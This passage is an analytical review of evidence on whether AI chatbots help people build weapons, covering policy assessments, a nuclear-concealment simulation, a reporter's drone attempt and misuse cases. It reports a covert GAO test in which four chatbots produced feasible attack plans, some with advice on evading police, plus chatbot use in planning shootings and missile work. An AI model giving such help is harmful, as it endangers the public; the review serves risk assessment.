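Policy assessments describe six broad barriers to building a dangerous device besides lack of skill: controlled materials, money, specialised manufacture, testing, organisation and the risk of being noticed. The experiments with novices and students barely tested these barriers. The Cambridge laboratory trial, for example, gave every participant a stocked laboratory and permission to work in it.

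How much AI matters depends partly on how the barriers combine. Suppose someone has an even chance of getting past each of the six, and success at one doesn't affect the others. They would get past all six about 1.6% of the time. If AI removed one barrier completely, their chance would still be low, but it would double to about 3.1%. If one of the remaining barriers was impassable for this person, help with the others would make no difference. In practice the barriers are linked, because a rich and well-run organisation will probably do better at all of them than someone working alone.

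### Three policy assessments

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, September 2025), a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, is the broadest of three recent assessments. Funded by a US defence agency, it examines how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The project team reviewed the literature, interviewed and surveyed specialists, and held a workshop over the course of a year.

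Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI is making some of the work more efficient but has not changed the main barriers. They expect well-resourced states to gain the most. For small groups, they think AI mainly makes information easier to find and understand. Many of their experts said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot act on the answers.

That last judgement may be too confident, since experts both overestimated and underestimated the novices in the Cambridge trial. Bajema and Zarka relied on experts because they found few historical cases or good datasets, so their conclusions are informed opinion rather than measurements.

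The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that leading AI companies set up. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) considers the narrower question of whether AI could help people steal civilian nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear site. It leaves out weapon design, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. It identifies access to nuclear material, rather than knowledge, as the principal bottleneck. AI might still be an "accelerant" for existing threats, because it can quickly collect and combine scattered information.

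The forum calls these findings preliminary. Its conclusion about materials fits Bajema and Zarka's well, but the two are not fully independent because the forum ran its workshops with the same Vienna centre. AI companies also have an interest in finding that the main bottleneck lies outside their products.

### A simulated race to hide a weapons programme

Allison and Herzog (2025) are more worried. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, published in the journal Risk Analysis, simulates a race between states trying to hide a nuclear weapons programme and the inspectors and intelligence agencies trying to find it. The states' concealment score starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while the monitors' detection score starts at 50 and rises in two steps. The further the detection score is ahead of the concealment score, the more likely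 monitors are to catch a programme, and their chance never falls below 10%.

| Assumed progress of AI | Early doubling time of the concealment score | Expected undetected programmes in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 0.17 | 16% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 0.26 | 23% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 0.40 | 33% |

The expected numbers are small because the simulation assumes that states start only one secret programme every twenty years on average, or half a programme in ten years. The 10% minimum chance of detection limits the expected number of undetected programmes to 0.45, and the fastest scenario comes close to that limit. If Allison and Herzog also assume that states start more programmes when they expect to avoid detection, the 33% rises to 76%.

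The results depend heavily on how fast the concealment score grows, which nobody has measured. Allison and Herzog took the seven-month doubling time from recent progress in AI models. They assume that AI lets a state manage with fewer people who have tacit knowledge, and that the state's ability to hide a programme could improve as quickly as the models do. Evidence from laboratories and workshops gives little support for this, because models have helped people much more with on-screen tasks than with physical work.

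In the fastest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after about a year. The simulation starts in 2025, so this would already have happened. We can't check, because the scores don't correspond to anything inspectors could count. Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to organise thinking, not a prediction. The index also concerns states, and a programme can go undetected without producing a weapon.

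All three assessments treat materials as a lasting constraint. Even Allison and Herzog's ceiling of 120 reflects the limits that materials and physics would impose on a state with superhuman design software. The assessments differ on knowledge. Allison and Herzog argue that commercial AI spreads faster than earlier technologies did, and that most states already have people who can use it. But Bajema and Zarka argue that people who understand AI seldom work in the same team as people who understand weapons, and that bringing them together is hard. MacKenzie and Spinardi's history of nuclear weapons suggests a position between these two, because missing know-how delayed determined states but didn't stop them. AI might shorten such a delay, but no public study has measured by how much.

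### What has changed, and what is unknown

The table gives a rough assessment of each barrier. "Unknown" means there is no public evidence on whether the barrier has changed, not that it has stayed the same.

| Barrier | Has AI changed it? |
|---|---|
| Controlled materials | No public sign that it has |
| Money | Probably cheaper software work; otherwise unknown |
| Specialised manufacture | Little sign of change beyond simple electronics |
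| Testing | Still necessary; unknown whether AI shortens it |
| Organisation | Unknown |
| Risk of being noticed | Unknown, with possible effects in both directions |

**Controlled materials.** Governments restrict some materials and equipment by licensing sales, guarding stocks and inspecting sites. Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that AI could help people search for supplies. Anthropic found accounts using Claude to support procurement for weapons programmes, according to a Reuters story in Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The story does not show that anyone obtained something they could not have obtained before. Finding a supplier also does not guarantee getting the goods. The MIT students had trouble getting ordinary engine parts from companies that AI had found for them, even though those companies had no legal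 reason to refuse.

**Money.** Bajema and Zarka judge that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost of a nuclear weapons programme, and that a specially trained AI system would need expensive computing, good data and skilled staff. Software work has probably become cheaper, because models now write code that a project once had to pay specialists to write. There seem to be no public figures on how much this changes the total cost of any hazardous project.

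**Specialised manufacture.** Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) says access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint "for now". Manufacturing also determined how fast work on the MIT jet engines went. In Georgia, a model made a circuit board without anyone touching the equipment, but the board was simple and the laboratory already had the machines. Bajema and Zarka expect that better robots could eventually weaken the manufacturing barrier.

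**Testing.** A design that works in simulation may fail when built, as the Georgia circuit board partly did. Anthropic ran its own weapons tests entirely in simulation, and it accepts that "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware" when the result has to work reliably. A model might still reduce the number of tests by explaining why one failed. Models diagnose faults fairly well if the user can describe what happened, but no public study has measured this for hazardous hardware.

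**Organisation.** Bajema and Zarka say bureaucratic inertia and poor coordination could derail a state's plans to use AI. Hymans gives similar reasons for failures in past nuclear projects, which did not use AI. A model could perhaps keep a small group organised, but it seems less likely to help where the leader punishes people for reporting bad news.

**The risk of being noticed.** Allison and Herzog write that AI may help states hide a programme, but also helps analysts search satellite images and trade records. They think states hiding programmes benefit sooner, because companies improve AI continuously while inspection agencies adopt new tools slowly. But a person who asks a commercial chatbot for help leaves a record with the company that runs it. Anthropic found its procurement cases this way, though nobody outside the companies knows how many similar users they miss.

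Bajema and Zarka also stress that few people try. They say even in biology, where harmful information has become easier to find over thirty years, few groups have gone from interest to action. Many who want to do harm prefer familiar methods. This preference reduces the number of attempts without making any single attempt harder, so attempts could increase quickly if people came to believe AI had made success likely.

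### One reporter's drone

Matt Smith, a freelance reporter, tested several of these barriers by spending months trying to build an autonomous attack drone with help from four popular chatbots. He set out to show that almost anyone could now build one. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in August 2026, is his account of the attempt.

The chatbots helped Smith make rapid progress on the software, most of it in a single day. The physical work was slow and full of mistakes, and the chatbots were bad at guessing what he had done wrong. He hired several people with relevant experience, and then another to interpret the advice of one of them. The prototype eventually flew a route by itself and crashed at the end of it, but it was not a working weapon.

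A single failure is very weak evidence of how often people would fail. Even if 95% of people like Smith succeeded, one attempt would fail one time in twenty. By the same one-in-twenty standard, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26% after ten failures in a row, and 3% after a hundred.

The attempt also does not measure uplift, because nobody tried the same project using only the internet for comparison. The experts Smith hired make it harder to separate the chatbots' contribution from theirs, and he might have got just as far with the experts and no AI. He might also have succeeded with another few weeks, since the prototype did fly. Someone who had built model aircraft before would have started well ahead of him.

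His account is better evidence about where the difficulty lay. Software took a day and hardware took months, and because both were part of the same project, comparing them doesn't require a second person. The difference fits what happened at MIT and in Anthropic's robot experiments. His account also shows an old kind of skill substitution, in which a novice pays people who already know how to do the work.

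Smith was making a documentary about the danger, so he had reason to want a dramatic result. The Bulletin also acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, which produced a well-known film about autonomous weapons. His account is more believable because he reported a failure. He predicts that a similar attempt will probably succeed within a few years unless governments regulate AI effectively. He may be right, but his attempt is not evidence of a trend, because he did not repeat it with older and newer models to see whether they were improving at the physical part.

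### A failed test in Yemen

A more serious attempt came to light in September 2026. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that people in northern Yemen had used Claude to try to develop missiles. According to Anthropic, their test failed and they did not succeed in "fielding an operational device". The company learned of the test when the users returned to ask Claude why it had failed, and has since blocked their accounts.

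Anthropic did not identify the users. The Houthi movement controls the area, but one of its officials said it would be "unreasonable and illogical" for the movement to rely on open sources for weapons. If the users belonged to it, they may have had workshops, money and experienced colleagues, and we could learn little about novices from their case.

Their question to Claude resembles the telephone calls that Collins's physicists made when their lasers did not work. A good answer could have saved them much trial and error. El Deeb does not report what Claude replied or whether they tried again, so the case shows that people want this kind of help but not how useful it is.

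### When a suspect has used a chatbot

Criminal cases could show whether AI made a difference, because investigators can read a suspect's chatbot conversations, but officials rarely say publicly whether it did. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, according to authorities. It does not report that officials thought the attacks would have failed or never happened without AI. These cases also concern planning, so they provide no evidence about whether a chatbot can help somebody build hardware.

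In November 2026 police raided a flat and evacuated 80 properties. Talker News covered the raid under the headline *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026), but officials do not appear to have said publicly whether the chatbot played a role.

Officials may have little reason to determine whether a suspect could have done the same with a search engine instead of a chatbot. Prosecutors generally have to prove what he did and intended, which a chat log can help them do, but they don't have to prove that the chatbot made a difference. To judge whether it did, investigators would need to know what he could already do, what else he had read and whether he followed the chatbot's advice. Even then they could only estimate, because nobody can rerun the case without the chatbot.

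In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly asked four leading chatbots for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible plans, each in under 12 hours. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months".

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but nobody carried one out. The test therefore shows that chatbots can save time on planning, but it did not test whether a novice could do the physical work. The claim about weeks or months also seems to be an estimate, since GAO had no comparison group working without chatbots. According to ABC News, staff tested each chatbot only once, and all four companies say they have since improved their safeguards. A GAO director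 nevertheless called misuse of the technology "a growing risk to our nation".

ABC News also reports that the plans from two of the chatbots included advice on avoiding police attention. The advice might reduce the risk of being noticed, but GAO did not test it, and advice that seems sensible may not work.

### What Anthropic says about its own models

Anthropic's latest judgement on physical weapons, published in September, is that models have become useful to people who want to develop conventional weapons, mainly because they can write specialised software that used to require scarce and expensive experts. Anthropic expects more groups to be able to develop precise weapons as a result. In its simulated tests, stronger models did better than weaker ones, though none could reliably handle the hardest versions.

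The company also says it has found people "successfully using models for this kind of work". This is compatible with the failed test in Yemen if the software did what the users wanted but the weapon as a whole did not work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It describes them as the most notable cases, not typical misuse, so they can't show how common such attempts are. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none involved the company's strongest models, possibly because the people had no access to them or because the safeguards worked. The cases may therefore understate what those models could do for the same people.

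Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of their activity. This is a reasonable way to study incidents, but it has no comparison group, so Anthropic has to guess what the same people would have done without Claude. A user who writes software twice as fast may not finish a weapon any sooner if building the hardware is what limits progress.

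Anthropic also publishes formal risk ratings. According to rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four threats Anthropic rates had become more serious since the previous report, although neither was above "low". One was the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic changed that rating after disclosing a gap in its automatic filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. A low rating therefore depends on the filters working as well as on what the model can do. The threats described in the commentary do not include physical devices, so these ratings don't show how risky Anthropic considers hazardous hardware.

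### Is there a case for caution anyway?

The public evidence that AI has enabled someone to build a dangerous device is weak. It would probably be weak even if the risk were growing, because researchers can't ethically ask novices to build weapons, people who succeed in secret don't publish, and governments keep much of what they know classified. The available studies use safer tasks, and deciding how far their results apply to dangerous devices takes some judgement.

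Rare successes are particularly hard to study. Suppose one person in a thousand could finish a dangerous device without AI, and two in a thousand could with it. If a thousand people tried, AI would lead to one more device, which could be a disaster. A trial would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, but the largest bench trial had 153 people in total.

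The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bajema and Zarka's experts gave their opinions before the current models existed, and the Cambridge trial used models from mid-2025. Anthropic added "for now" to its remark about manufacturing. Waiting for clear proof could mean acting only after somebody has succeeded in building hazardous hardware.

However, these arguments apply to almost any technology that might help someone do harm, so they can't settle how much caution is worthwhile. Bajema and Zarka warn that overreacting also has drawbacks, including drawing attention away from other threats. A model that refused every question about motors, welding or high voltage would fail the students and hobbyists who ask most of them. The Frontier Model Forum sees a similar difficulty in its own field, where knowledge that is harmful by itself is hard to identify. It suggests that protecting nuclear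 sites and materials better may do more good than focusing on the knowledge models contain.

Such measures are easier to justify because they help whether or not AI provides much uplift. Bajema and Zarka recommend stronger export controls and nuclear safeguards, along with regular tests of new models. Allison and Herzog want governments to invest early in better detection. In their simulation, three large improvements over six years cut the ten-year chance of an undetected programme from 16% to less than 1% if AI progress is limited, and from 23% to 12% in the middle scenario.

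In the fastest scenario, the same investment cuts the chance only from 33% to 32%. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then have to rely more on controlling the technologies, including AI models, and on giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons. This policy is much more expensive, and the case for it depends on the assumption about tacit knowledge, which nobody has yet tested.
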